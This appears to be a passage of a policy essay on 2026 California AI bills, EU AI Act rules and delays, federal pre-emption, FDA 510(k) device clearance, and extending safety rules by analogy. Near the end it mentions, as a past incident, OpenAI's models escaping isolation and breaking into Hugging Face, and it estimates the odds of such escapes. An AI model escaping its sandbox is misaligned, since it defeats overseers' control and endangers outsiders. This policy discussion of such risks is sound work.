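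In September OpenAI endorsed four more California bills, including some it had previously declined to support. One of them, SB 813, would set up a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks. Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that "harmonization does not mean freezing requirements in place".

Some observers suspect that OpenAI wants rules its competitors will struggle to afford. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the company describes its new safeguards as a cause of "great cost and delays to frontier research". A large developer can absorb such costs more easily than a small one. But Lehane wanted mandatory rules to apply only to a handful of well-funded laboratories. Rules that exempt startups can't put them at a direct disadvantage, though they could still hurt a smaller company trying to catch up with the leaders.

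AB 1 would cover more of the danger than SB 53, but it would also reach more of the companies competing with OpenAI. Its test of research spending would cover a well-funded startup with no sales, which SB 53's revenue test misses. Its lower compute threshold would also bring in more models. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 operations and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Mowshowitz rejects the charge that such bills favour the leading developers, because the bills' main restrictions fall on those developers.

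The Next Web quotes Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, who noted that some companies now asking for regulation had tried to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier. However, a company can support a useful rule for selfish reasons, and OpenAI's position did move towards stricter law. Its support for stricter law will face a harder test if OpenAI has to choose between AB 1 and a weaker alternative.

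### The bills of December 2026

AB 1 would correct the failure that the breach exposed. In her summary, Bauer-Kahan complains that the public learned about the summer's incidents mostly because companies chose to disclose them. The bill would require developers to report such incidents and to assess a model for catastrophic risk both before using it internally and before releasing it.

A second bill, Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, goes beyond both SB 53 and SB 1047. Newsweek reports that it would make developers publish monthly figures on how they divide computing power between research, safety and serving customers. It would also let the state cap the share used for frontier research, require a minimum share for reducing risk, and delay the use of new models to automate AI research. Other senators proposed a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators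 introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

A cap on the share of computing power used for research might work differently from a cap on the amount. Suppose a company uses 60 units for research and 40 for everything else, and the state limits research to half of the total. The company could cut its research to 40 units, or it could add 20 units elsewhere and keep all 60. The state would also have to limit the total to be sure of slowing the research. Mowshowitz reports that an OpenAI employee who likes AB 1 is worried about the proportional caps in SB 27.

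Both bills have influential support. Attorney General Bonta is a sponsor, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on AI legislation in January. Mowshowitz also lists supporters who work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though they were speaking for themselves, not their employers.

These bills are not yet law. In July 2025 legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53, then removed it before the bill passed in September. Companies that accept regulation in principle may again find particular duties too expensive, and negotiations over those duties have barely begun.

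### Europe's optional code

The European Union started with a broader law, the AI Act, but it gives little detail on how developers of the most capable models should carry out their duties. A code of practice published in July 2025 supplies the details. Developers can sign it and use it to show that they comply with the Act. Developers that don't sign have the same legal duties and must show compliance another way.

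The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models that pose systemic risk. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI all signed the code, although Google warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that other parts of the code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions were an overreach.

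A company's response to the code doesn't reliably show how careful it is about safety. xAI accepted the chapter most relevant to catastrophic risk, and a company could object to the copyright rules without opposing safety tests. Meta refused to sign the code but is still bound by the Act. The Commission has said that companies outside the code may receive more requests for information, because it will know less about how they comply.

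Signing the code doesn't always bring strict oversight either. The code calls for independent evaluators, but according to CSIS, a developer may skip them if its model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or if it can't find suitable experts. The industry had argued that even requiring independent evaluators went beyond the Act. The similarity exception gives a developer some reason to describe a new model as similar to an old one.

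OpenAI's 2025 letter to California shows how a company can use an optional code in one place to seek lighter treatment in another. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI regulation*, describe a wider contest in which governments use regulation to promote their own interests, while companies try to influence the rules and sometimes to capture them. In their account, companies can move work to the most lenient place if countries adopt different rules, but complying with many sets of rules is costly. Countries with similar interests may respond by agreeing on common rules.

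A company that operates in many jurisdictions therefore has good reason to want common rules, but also a reason to want them weak. California could accept evidence prepared for the EU without treating a signature as proof of compliance. Companies would not have to run the same test twice, and California would still decide whether the test was adequate.

### The digital omnibus

The AI Act's strictest product rules have moved in the opposite direction from the California bills. They cover high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or education, and were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. Mistral signed the code of practice the same summer, so it was cooperating with one part of the law while lobbying to delay another.

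The Commission at first ruled out a pause, but that November it proposed one as part of a "digital omnibus", a package of changes to several EU laws. The high-risk rules would apply by 2 December 2027, or by 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on the two dates in May 2026. The delay is 12 months for AI built into products and 16 months for other high-risk AI.

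The Commission's main explanation was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. This was a real problem, because a company can't easily follow a requirement for accuracy or human oversight before anyone has agreed on how to test it. But the companies' campaign, and pressure from the American government and technology companies, also made a delay more attractive. The public record doesn't show how much each factor mattered.

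Postponing a law can weaken it even if its text stays the same. A company that spent money to be ready by August 2026 gained no legal advantage over one that waited. If companies expect a second delay, more of them will wait, and their lack of preparation will become an argument for granting one.

The omnibus did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models. The Commission gained the power to enforce those duties on schedule in August 2026 and can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act already contained broad duties and the power to demand information, so the AI Office could question OpenAI and Anthropic about their summer incidents, and ask for more as its concerns grew, without a new law.

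### How much the first laws contributed

California's history gives some support to the stepping-stone view. AB 1 amends SB 53 and relies on the same emergency office. Because SB 53 set a reporting threshold, a state official also had to say publicly whether the breach met it, and the answer revealed a specific gap for lawmakers to correct.

But lawmakers learned less from SB 53's reports than its supporters had hoped. OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside researchers supplied most of the information about the breach. Audits and shutdown powers were already in SB 1047, so legislators did not need experience with SB 53 to think of them. Newsom's order and the new bills also followed a series of alarming incidents and rapid improvement in AI's abilities. California might have reached much the same point in December 2026 even if it had passed no law in 2025.

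Hellman's theory explains less of what happened after SB 53 passed. Companies had their clearest success earlier, when opposition helped weaken SB 1047's successors before they became law. Ordinary lobbying is enough to explain that success, because the companies did not yet have a partial reform to defend. OpenAI's warning about policy creep fits the theory better, but the company changed course within weeks. A public scandal had made the weak law harder to defend, and perhaps less useful to OpenAI.

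The European case shows why it is not enough to compare weak first laws. The EU passed a broad law and then delayed one of its most demanding parts, partly because companies and standards bodies were not ready. Starting with a stronger law did not guarantee steady progress, but it did give the Commission powers over general-purpose models that it could use when the incidents occurred.

### Federal pre-emption

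A federal law could stop this process or replace it with something better. Pre-emption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress can set a floor, which lets states require more, or a ceiling, which does not.

An early federal ceiling on state AI regulation would have prevented the California experiment. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on such regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Wiener's press release. That December, President Trump issued an executive order to challenge state AI laws in court and restrict some federal funding to states whose laws his administration considered onerous.

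The Great American AI Act, the Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 2026, would pre-empt state laws on model development for three years, longer than the 26 months between Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and the introduction of AB 1. Newsweek reports that the draft could conflict with some of California's proposed rules on testing and controlling AI development.

The draft would also impose its own duties. According to CSIS, it includes the main elements of the state laws and a system of independent verification organisations. OpenAI published a similar plan the same week. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, this plan would write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law. If Congress copied the incident definition those states share, it would repeat their mistake nationally, and a ceiling would stop any state from correcting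 it.

Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on what the states would otherwise do. Suppose AI causes 85 units of harm a year under the present state laws and would cause 50 under AB 1, and that AB 1 has a 40% chance of passing. Without a federal law, the expected harm is then 71 units. A federal ceiling that reduced harm to 75 would be better than the present laws but worse than leaving the states free to act. One that reduced it to 65 would be better than leaving them free, even though AB 1 would have reduced harm further if it had passed.

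The chance that California will act has risen since the draft appeared, so a federal law now has to offer more to justify overriding the states. Nobody had formally introduced the draft by early December. The new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, and California's legislature starts its main session the next day (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*).

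## Medical device clearance in the United States: approval by likeness to earlier products

The EU's code of practice lets an AI developer skip independent evaluation of a model that is similar to one already considered safe enough. American regulators have used a similar comparison for medical devices since 1976, and each newly cleared device can become the basis for clearing the next.

Under the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices into three classes by risk. Toothbrushes are in Class I, infusion pumps in Class II, and the riskiest devices in Class III. A company normally needs premarket approval to sell a Class III device, and this is the only route that requires clinical data. Many other devices go through a less demanding route named after section 510(k) of the law. The company notifies the FDA at least 90 days before it starts selling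 the device, and the FDA clears it if it is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market.

Many high-risk devices were already on sale in 1976, so Congress let older types of Class III device, and new devices equivalent to them, use the lighter 510(k) route until the FDA required premarket approval for that type. In 1990 Congress told the FDA to set a schedule for finishing the move to premarket approval. At the end of 2012, 19 types of Class III device could still use the 510(k) route, including metal-on-metal hip implants.

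The FDA says the 510(k) route aims to make safe and effective devices available and to promote innovation. It asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, to review how well the route was working. The resulting report, *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), concluded that Congress had not written these aims into the law. The statute mainly required the FDA to decide whether a new device was similar enough to an earlier one to be regulated in the same way.

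### The legal test

The agency's guidance, FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014), puts the test in the form of a flowchart. Reviewers answer these questions in order:

1. Is the predicate legally on the market? It can be a device from before May 1976, one that the FDA has moved out of Class III, or one that the FDA cleared through the 510(k) route itself.
2. Do the two devices have the same intended use?
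3. Do they have the same technology, with no significant change in materials, design, energy source or other features? If so, they are equivalent.
4. If the technology differs, do the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness? If so, the devices are not equivalent.
5. If the questions are the same, do the data show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate?

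The fourth question determines how far a new design can depart from an old one. In one of the FDA's examples, a company compares a knee implant that has a new coating with an earlier implant that has a different coating. Reviewers would ask the same questions about both coatings, such as whether the body tolerates them and whether they affect how the implant stays in place, so the comparison can continue. In another example, a company replaces a mechanical tool for cutting embryos with a laser. The laser fails the test because its heat could damage the embryo, which was never a concern with the mechanical tool. Its maker would then need premarket approval or, for a lower-risk device, a separate process called De Novo.

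Such failures are rare. The Institute of Medicine reported that about 15% of the Class II and Class III submissions decided in fiscal years 2005 to 2007 involved new technological characteristics, and that the FDA found 99.5% of these equivalent. Careful review could also produce such a figure, because companies have little reason to file a hopeless application and the FDA can ask for more data before it decides. But since 1997 Congress has required the agency to consider the "least burdensome" way of showing equivalence and to request only the minimum information needed.

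### How small differences add up

According to the Institute of Medicine, the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990 confirmed that a predicate could be a device first sold after 1976. Device D can therefore be equivalent to C, which was equivalent to B, which was equivalent to A. If A went on sale before 1976, the FDA may never have examined whether it was safe. Advisory panels sorted the old devices into classes by type, but nobody systematically assessed the individual products.

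A calculation with invented numbers shows how risk can grow along a chain of clearances. Suppose tests can't detect a difference in risk of less than 5%, so a device almost 5% riskier than its predicate still passes as equivalent. If every new device is riskier by that margin, the 20th successor is about 2.65 times as risky as the first device, even though every reviewer did the comparison correctly. If the FDA had compared all 20 successors with the first device, none could have been more than about 5% riskier than it.

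Real chains of devices don't necessarily get worse, since engineers usually try to improve a product. But 20 small improvements would also go unmeasured, because reviewers compare each device with its immediate predicate. No step requires them to establish that the device is safe and works in patients, which was the original aim.

### The metal-on-metal hip

A hip replacement has a ball that sits on a stem in the thigh bone and turns inside a cup in the pelvis. DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, made both the ball and the cup of its ASR XL from a cobalt-chromium alloy. The FDA cleared the ASR XL in July 2008 without a clinical study.

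*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, by Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg (New England Journal of Medicine, 2013), traces the implant's ancestry back more than five decades through 95 devices, including 52 cup components and 15 heads and sleeves. The chain ends with three metal-on-metal hips from before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. Surgeons had stopped using all three long before 2008 because patients who received them were much more likely to need a second operation, according to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013).

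DePuy's own filings show how the design changed in the last part of the chain.

| FDA clearance | Product | Head diameter | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2000 | Pinnacle liner | 28 mm | Minor changes to an earlier liner, the Ultima, to fit a different shell |
| December 2000 | Pinnacle liner | 36 mm | Larger head |
| August 2005 | ASR | 39–55 mm | One-piece cup in place of a shell and liner, and mostly much larger heads |
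| December 2006 | Pinnacle liner | 40 and 44 mm | Larger heads |
| July 2008 | ASR XL | 57–63 mm | Larger cups and heads |

In less than eight years, the largest head grew from 28 to 63 millimetres. DePuy presented each change as modest. In the October 2000 filing, reproduced in Innolitics' *Pinnacle Metal-on-Metal Acetabular Cup Liners*, it called the new liner "nearly identical" to the Ultima. In the 2008 filing, reproduced in Innolitics' *DePuy ASR XL Modular Acetabular Cup System*, it listed seven predicates and wrote that a modification was "simply being made to add additional cup sizes".

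According to *Predictive factors affecting long-term survivorship of ASR metal-on-metal total hip arthroplasty*, surgeons had reason to want larger heads because they seemed likely to wear less and to slip out of the cup less often. Testing whether this design had those advantages would have taken a clinical study, which the law did not require.

DePuy Orthopaedics also used two of the products to support each other's clearance. Its *510(k) Summary* (2005) justified the ASR partly by its similarity to the Pinnacle liners, which then took heads of up to 36 millimetres. A year later, DePuy wanted to sell Pinnacle liners for heads of 40 and 44 millimetres. In the filing, included in Innolitics' *DePuy Pinnacle Metal-on-Metal Acetabular Cup Liners*, DePuy pointed out that these sizes fell within the range already cleared for the ASR. The only new evidence was bench testing.

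Ardaugh and colleagues also objected to the way DePuy combined predicates. The ASR XL's surface, metal-on-metal joint and large head each resembled a feature of an earlier device, but no earlier device had combined all three. Evidence about each feature separately can't show how they will behave together, because a larger head might wear well in one kind of cup and badly in another.

### What happened to patients

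In failed implants, the two metal surfaces shed tiny particles as they wore. *Framing the failure of medical implants* describes patients with unexplained pain and high levels of metal in their blood, and adds that a hip could be failing even if the patient felt nothing. Other patients had loose implants or damaged tissue around the joint.

The Australian joint registry, which tracks how long implants last, reported high rates of revision (further surgery to repair or replace the implant) for the ASR in 2007, a year before the FDA cleared the larger sizes. In 2010 the registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of ASR patients had needed a revision within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the implant in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand", and worldwide in 2010.

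About 93,000 people received an ASR hip between 2003 and 2010, according to *Living with a recalled implant*. If 13% of them needed a revision within five years, that would be about 12,000 people, at least 9,000 more than at the ordinary rate. The estimate is rough because the 93,000 includes people who received a second version of the implant, which resurfaced the hip instead of replacing it, and the two versions may have failed at different rates.

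The last step in the chain also can't be the main cause of the harm. A five-year revision rate published in 2010 must come from patients operated on by about 2005, so it describes the earlier ASR sizes, not those the FDA cleared in 2008. The design was already failing in patients abroad when DePuy asked to add larger sizes, but it was still a lawful predicate.

The registries discovered the problem because they compared the ASR with all other conventional hip replacements, and the difference was visible after nine months. The FDA had instead compared it with predicates that DePuy selected. Ardaugh and colleagues argue that a clinical trial might have revealed the high revision rate before the implant went on sale.

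### What clearance shows about safety

In 2011, the Institute of Medicine found that the 510(k) process generally isn't intended to evaluate safety and effectiveness, and that the FDA can't make it do so while the standard is similarity to any previously cleared device. Clearance means only that the FDA considers a device as safe and effective as its predicate, the earlier device it was compared with. If nobody tested the predicate, clearance gives little independent evidence that either device is safe or effective.

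The Institute's committee found that the FDA collected too little information after devices went on sale for anyone to be sure whether cleared devices were safe. It saw no public-health crisis and said it was not suggesting that "all, many, or even any" of them were unsafe. Doctors had used many of the older devices for decades, which gave some confidence in them.

Long use is a reasonable argument for a device that doctors still choose, but surgeons had used the three original metal-on-metal hips and given them up, which counts against those devices. The FDA still had to accept them as predicates for new devices. By law, a device loses its status as a predicate only if the FDA removes it from the market or a court finds it adulterated or misbranded. If a company voluntarily withdraws a failing product, later devices can still be compared to it. Jeffrey Shuren, then head of the FDA's device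 centre, said in 2012 that the agency was legally required to accept such predicates.

Some evidence suggests that devices inherit problems from their predicates. Kushal Kadakia and colleagues reported in the medical journal JAMA in 2023 that devices cleared on the basis of predicates with Class I recalls, the most serious kind, were about six times as likely to have such a recall. Inherited design flaws would explain this. But a predicate is usually the same kind of device as its successor, and some kinds are riskier than others, so the link may partly reflect the risks of that kind of device.

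### The case for keeping the route

The 510(k) route is faster and cheaper than premarket approval for both companies and the FDA. It also makes sense for small changes. One of the FDA's examples is a dialysis catheter that combines the external part of one cleared catheter with the tip of another. Running a full clinical trial of every such combination would delay useful products, and doctors might learn very little from it. The FDA also says it needs more evidence as the differences that could affect safety grow.

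Supporters of the clearance route point to the small number of Class I recalls among cleared devices. The Institute of Medicine considered this weak evidence, because recalls depend on someone noticing a problem and devices on the market were poorly monitored. It was equally cautious about the opposite argument, since a few scandals in the news don't show that the whole programme is failing. It found no data that could settle whether the route helps or hinders innovation.

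The cost difference affects what companies do. A company that can describe its product as a variation on an old one avoids a much more demanding review, so it has a reason to choose predicates and wording that emphasise similarity. This is avoision when the company splits a large change into steps small enough to pass, but not when the product really is similar. A company that was developing its products gradually could make the same filings as one that was splitting up a large change, and the ASR filings don't show which DePuy was doing.

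### AI-based devices

The FDA has authorised most AI products for medical use through the 510(k) route. *Role of AI in clinical decision-making* found that 103 of 104 machine-learning devices authorised between May 2021 and April 2023 took this route. An earlier count reported by Healthcare Dive put the share at 96%, with 18 devices going through De Novo and three through premarket approval.

AI devices also need predicates, and the first ones had to use products without AI. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger, 2023) maps the predicates of AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third of these devices descended from a non-AI device in the first generation. The AI's task often changed along the chain of predicates, especially in radiology. Only a few recalls might have involved the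 AI itself.

In a hypothetical chain of clearances, the FDA first clears software that displays a scan, then a version that measures a shape the doctor has outlined, then one that finds the shape by itself, and finally one that moves urgent scans to the top of the doctor's list. The first program can fail by showing a poor image, while the last can fail by leaving a stroke patient at the bottom of the list, perhaps because the patient's hospital uses a scanner missing from the training data. A reviewer can learn almost nothing about that risk from the display software's good safety record, because the two programs perform different tasks.

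Whether the FDA would stop this chain depends on how broadly it defines the "intended use" and the safety questions. If the intended use is "helping doctors read scans", all four programs share it. However, the FDA tells its reviewers to look closely at certain changes, such as a move from diagnosing patients to screening healthy people. It can also require data on an AI program's accuracy, so a new device may have been tested even if it differs greatly from the first product in the chain.

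An accurate device may still not benefit patients. A program might, for example, find more small tumours without helping anyone live longer if most of those tumours would never have caused harm. The number of authorised AI devices rose from 1,016 at the end of 2024 to 1,357 in a count published in August 2026. A team led by MIT researchers found that companies had tested whether only three of them improved patients' health, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*. Many of these products only advise a doctor, which limits the damage an error can do if the doctor checks the advice.

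Companies also have reasons to describe the same product differently to regulators, who are more likely to clear something familiar, and to customers, who may prefer something new. *Study: Some devices claim AI/ML capabilities in marketing* (Craven, 2023) reports that researchers compared the marketing of software-based devices with their 510(k) summaries. For about a fifth of the devices, the marketing contained claims about AI that were missing from the summary or hard to reconcile with it.

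### Attempts at reform

The Institute of Medicine recommended replacing the 510(k) route for Class II devices once the FDA had gathered enough information to design a better one. National Law Review noted at the time that nobody expected the agency to adopt the recommendation. Five months later, the FDA published draft guidance on applying the existing test, which seemed to end doubts about the route's future, according to FDAnews' *FDA Devises Flow Chart to Guide 510(k) Evaluations* (2011).

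Smaller reforms followed, and the hip implant is a useful check on each of them.

In its final guidance of 2014, the FDA rejected "split predicates", in which a company uses one device to show the same intended use and another, with a different intended use, to show similar technology. This rule might not have blocked the ASR XL's clearance, because the FDA still lets a company combine features from several predicates that share an intended use, as in the dialysis catheter example. Most of the ASR XL's predicates were parts for total hip replacements.

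In 2018 the FDA proposed encouraging companies to use predicates less than ten years old. That could help where a company relies directly on an outdated product, but a chain of recent predicates can still lead back to a failed design from the 1960s. The ASR XL's closest predicates dated from 2005 and January 2008, so it would have met the limit easily.

In draft guidance from 2023, the FDA advised companies to avoid predicates with unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls. This advice is aimed at the weakness that Ardaugh and colleagues identified, but FDA guidance is not binding, and it works only if someone has already recognised the problem. For example, DePuy had not yet recalled the ASR when it asked the FDA to clear the larger sizes.

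In 2019, the FDA made a more fundamental change by opening a version of the route based on performance criteria. For some well-understood types of device, a company can show that its product meets performance levels set by the agency instead of testing it directly against a predicate. A fixed level prevents small losses from adding up over 20 devices, because the twentieth has to meet the same level as the first. But it protects patients only if the FDA measures the right things. An artificial hip could pass a laboratory strength test and still shed metal into a patient's blood.

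The FDA eventually required premarket approval for metal-on-metal hips, as Congress had intended in 1976. In May 2011 it ordered manufacturers to study how the implants were performing in patients (Pew Charitable Trusts, *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants*, 2012). A 2012 law made it easier to move old Class III devices to premarket approval by letting the agency issue an order instead of a full regulation. The FDA issued the order for metal-on-metal total hips in 2016, 40 years after the original law and six years after the worldwide recall. In a 2013 statement from UCSF, where she worked, Redberg pointed out that even premarket approval doesn't guarantee a randomised trial. She wanted the FDA to require both.

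## Extending a safety rule to new cases without losing its aim

Courts, like the FDA's device reviewers, decide new cases by comparing them to earlier ones, and they have often done it well. This is called extension by analogy, which means applying a rule to a case its drafters did not foresee because the case shares the feature that justified the rule. AI laws will need it because developers keep building things that no legislature has described. The danger is drift, in which a rule's effect gradually moves away from its aim.

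### How courts outgrew the "inherently dangerous" product

The law professor Edward Levi gave the classic account of how legal rules are extended to new cases in *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1949). He traced a century of cases on when the maker of a faulty product is responsible to an injured person who did not buy it from the maker.

For most of the nineteenth century, courts rarely let injured people sue a negligent maker or repairer with whom they had no contract. In 1842 an English court rejected a claim by a mail coach driver who was injured when his coach broke down, because the man responsible for maintaining it had made that promise to the Postmaster General, not to the driver. But courts made an exception for goods that were dangerous in themselves, such as poison, and New York's judges then had to decide which other goods qualified.

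| Year | Product | Did the exception apply? |
|---|---|---|
| 1852 | Poison labelled as a harmless medicine | Yes |
| 1870 | Balance wheel for a circular saw | No |
| 1873 | Steam boiler | No |
| 1882 | Painter's scaffold | Yes |
| 1909 | Large coffee urn | Yes |
| 1916 | Car with a defective wheel | Yes |

Danger alone can't explain this list, because an exploding boiler can do at least as much damage as an exploding coffee urn. Levi explained it by arguing that judges work by example. A judge notices that two cases are similar, states the rule behind the first, and applies it to the second. The rule changes a little each time, because the judge has to restate it to fit the new facts.

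Levi thought that legal categories built by comparing cases pass through three stages. Judges first create the category, then treat it as fixed and sort new cases into or out of it, and finally stretch it so far that its name no longer helps anyone decide a case.

The "inherently dangerous" category reached the last stage in *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916). A wooden wheel on Donald MacPherson's Buick broke and the car collapsed, injuring him. He had bought it from a dealer, so he had no contract with Buick. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that a product is a thing of danger if careless manufacture is reasonably certain to put life at risk. If it is, and the maker knows that people other than the buyer will use it without testing it again, the maker must make it carefully. Many products can meet these criteria, so courts had much less need for a special list.

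The exception had expanded well beyond poison, but Cardozo tied it back to its original reason, foreseeable danger to people outside the contract. FDA reviewers comparing a hip implant with its predicate had no step that tied the comparison back to the rule's purpose. Even so, the common law took 64 years to extend the exception from poison to cars, and in the meantime neither manufacturers nor injured people could be sure which products it covered.

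### What makes a likeness relevant

Any two things are alike in some way, so a similarity proves nothing until someone explains why it matters. Cass Sunstein made this point in *On Analogical Reasoning* (1993), and his *Analogical Reasoning* (2021) restates the process of reasoning by analogy in five steps: (1) an old case has certain features; (2) a new case shares some of them; (3) the law treats the old case in a certain way; (4) a principle explains that treatment; and (5) the same principle covers the new case. Finding the principle is the hardest step.

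Most of the disagreement is over which principle a rule serves. SB 53, for example, requires a transparency report when a model is released. If the report is meant to tell customers what they are buying, the requirement shouldn't apply to a model that has no customers. But an unreleased model could also need a report if the purpose is to give outsiders some warning of a danger they may face.

Some scholars doubt that analogy adds anything. Larry Alexander's *Bad Beginnings* (1996) calls lawyers' supposed special skill of reasoning by analogy "a fantasy". A judge who has stated a principle can simply apply it, and one who hasn't may be acting on a hunch. Schauer and Spellman's *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience* (2017) gives the partial answer that training and experience affect which similarities a lawyer notices, so an expert's hunch can be better than a beginner's. This is less reassuring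 for AI, because a judge who has heard contract cases for 20 years may have no feel for which differences between two models matter.

Differences between cases matter as much as similarities when extending a rule. *Exemplary Reasoning* (Brewer, 1996) uses the Massachusetts case of *Mills v. Wyman*, in which a stranger nursed a sick man and the man's father later promised to pay the stranger's costs. Courts had enforced some promises to pay debts that were no longer legally binding, such as debts that were too old, but those debtors had received something in exchange for their debts. The court refused to enforce the father's promise because he had received nothing, since his son was an adult responsible for his own debts.

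### Why the wording and the reason come apart

Even a well-written rule doesn't match its reason exactly. Frederick Schauer, a legal philosopher, illustrated this in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) with a restaurant that bans dogs because they annoy the diners. The ban keeps out even a quiet, well-trained dog and does nothing about other sources of annoyance.

Schauer did not think this made rules foolish. If the waiter may ignore the sign whenever a particular dog seems harmless, the waiter's judgment about annoyance has replaced the rule about dogs. People accept some wrong results because rules make decisions predictable and limit who gets to make them. Anyone who extends a rule to match its purpose gives up part of that benefit.

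New technology tends to widen the mismatch between a rule and its aim. In *Structuring Techlaw*, Crootof and Ard (2021) give the example of an American law on home music recording whose drafters did not expect people to play music on computers. The law did not cover recordings on hard drives, which left out MP3 players, and it was obsolete within six years.

Extending an old rule to a new case can fail just as badly. Treaties of 1930 and 1936 applied the rules for surface warships to submarines, requiring them to ensure the safety of a merchant ship's passengers and crew before sinking it. A submarine had no room for these people and could not safely escort the ship to port. Navies widely ignored the requirement in the Second World War, though it still technically binds the countries that signed.

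Crootof and Ard conclude that lawyers should look for a technology's "legally salient characteristics", the traits that matter for a given rule. A wagon and a car both have four wheels, which matters for a law on axles but not for one on speed limits. A law's purpose can settle whether a trait is relevant, but people may disagree about the purpose. For example, one statute let the government seize wagons that carried liquor into prohibited areas. Someone who thinks the law was aimed at liquor would apply it to cars too, but in 1916 a federal court in Montana decided that it didn't cover them.

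### A procedure for extending a safety rule

Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, says Crootof and Ard are right to rely on analogy but that their approach depends on untested claims about how lawyers actually reason. Another review in Jotwell describes Ryan Calo's proposal, in the book *Law and Technology*, to replace the field's habit of intuition and analogy with a four-step method. Writing the steps down can't guarantee a good answer, but it lets other people see where they disagree. For safety rules, the accounts above suggest six steps:

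1. State the harm that the rule should prevent.
2. Name the feature that made the original case dangerous.
3. Check whether the new case has that feature.
4. Look for new differences that would make the rule useless or harmful there.
5. Compare the new case with the rule's aim, not with the last extension.
6. Set a limit on the extension and a date for reviewing it.

The submarine treaties went wrong at the fourth step. The fifth step guards against the kind of chain that led to the metal-on-metal hip. Suppose the first case has features 1 to 5, the second has 2 to 6, the third has 3 to 7, and so on. Each new case shares four of its five features with the one before, but the sixth has features 6 to 10 and shares none with the first.

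The last step is there because analogies are hard to undo. Crootof and Ard warn that a technology's legal category affects how it develops, so an early mistake can become entrenched before anyone knows how people will use the product.

### Two unreleased models

SB 53's transparency report requirement shows how the steps work. Suppose legislators want to extend it to models that a company uses internally, and two such models were trained with the same amount of compute. One works for employees as an agent, with internet access and permission to act without asking, while the other runs in an isolated test environment where researchers study it.

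If the harm is injury to people outside the company who had no warning of a model's dangers, release is dangerous because the model's output then reaches them without the developer checking it first. The internal agent's output can also reach them unchecked, because the agent can send messages, change websites and run code on other people's computers. The isolated model's output can't reach them as long as the isolation works.

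The fourth step changes what the duty should look like. Nobody outside the company can misuse the agent directly, and the company can switch it off at any time, unlike a model whose parameters it has published. A public report might also help attackers. Crootof and Ard note that AI researchers often borrow the case for openness from software security, where engineers can patch a flaw once they know about it. A model's weakness may be much harder to fix. These considerations favour a full report to the state, with a shorter public summary, before the company gives the agent access to the internet.

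Requiring a report before the isolated model is used would be circular, because the company needs to test the model to find out what to report. But isolation can fail, as it did when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. If each test carried a 1% chance of escape, a company that ran 50 independent tests a year would have about a 40% chance of at least one escape. It would be better to require the company to have someone check the isolation before testing and to report any failure.

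| | Internal agent | Isolated test model |
|---|---|---|
| Can it affect outsiders unchecked? | Yes | Not while the isolation works |
| Important new difference | Publishing details may help attackers | Tests must come before a report |
| Suitable duty | Report to the state before giving it access | Check the isolation and report failures |

The access itself should trigger the rule, whatever the company calls the project. Otherwise a developer could avoid the rule by calling its agent a "test". If legislators had instead aimed to inform customers, neither model would need a report. They should therefore state the aim in the statute so that later readers don't have to guess it.

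Suppose someone then proposes extending the rule to a model that has no internet access but writes code for the company's products. If engineers approve its code without really reading it, the model does reach people outside the company, so the rule's aim supports covering it. A third model, which arranges meetings on the company's internal network, is also internal and automated, but it has no comparable route to outsiders, so the rule should not extend to it.

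Legislators could limit the new duty by keeping the existing threshold of 10^26 operations and letting the duty expire after three years unless they renew it. Before deciding whether to renew it, they could review whether the state had learned anything new from the reports. They could also check whether companies were having an employee click to approve every action the agent took on the internet, which would satisfy the rule's wording without much checking.

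### Legal tools that look past the wording

The procedure helps decide what the law should be, but someone still needs the power to change it. A California judge could hardly make this extension alone, because SB 53's definition of deployment leaves out internal use. Lawmakers can leave more room for such extensions in several ways, but each makes the law harder to predict.

The easiest method is purposive interpretation, in which a court reads the words in light of the law's purpose. In 1892 the US Supreme Court considered a statute that banned bringing foreigners into the country under contract to perform "labor or service of any kind". A New York church had hired an English clergyman. The words covered him, but the Court decided that Congress had meant manual labour and ruled for the church. Purposive interpretation needs no new legislation, but companies have to guess which purpose a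 court will choose. Guessing is especially hard with the EU's AI Act because, as Yew and colleagues explain, it is supposed to promote innovation as well as protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Those purposes could conflict in a dispute over the Act's research exemption.

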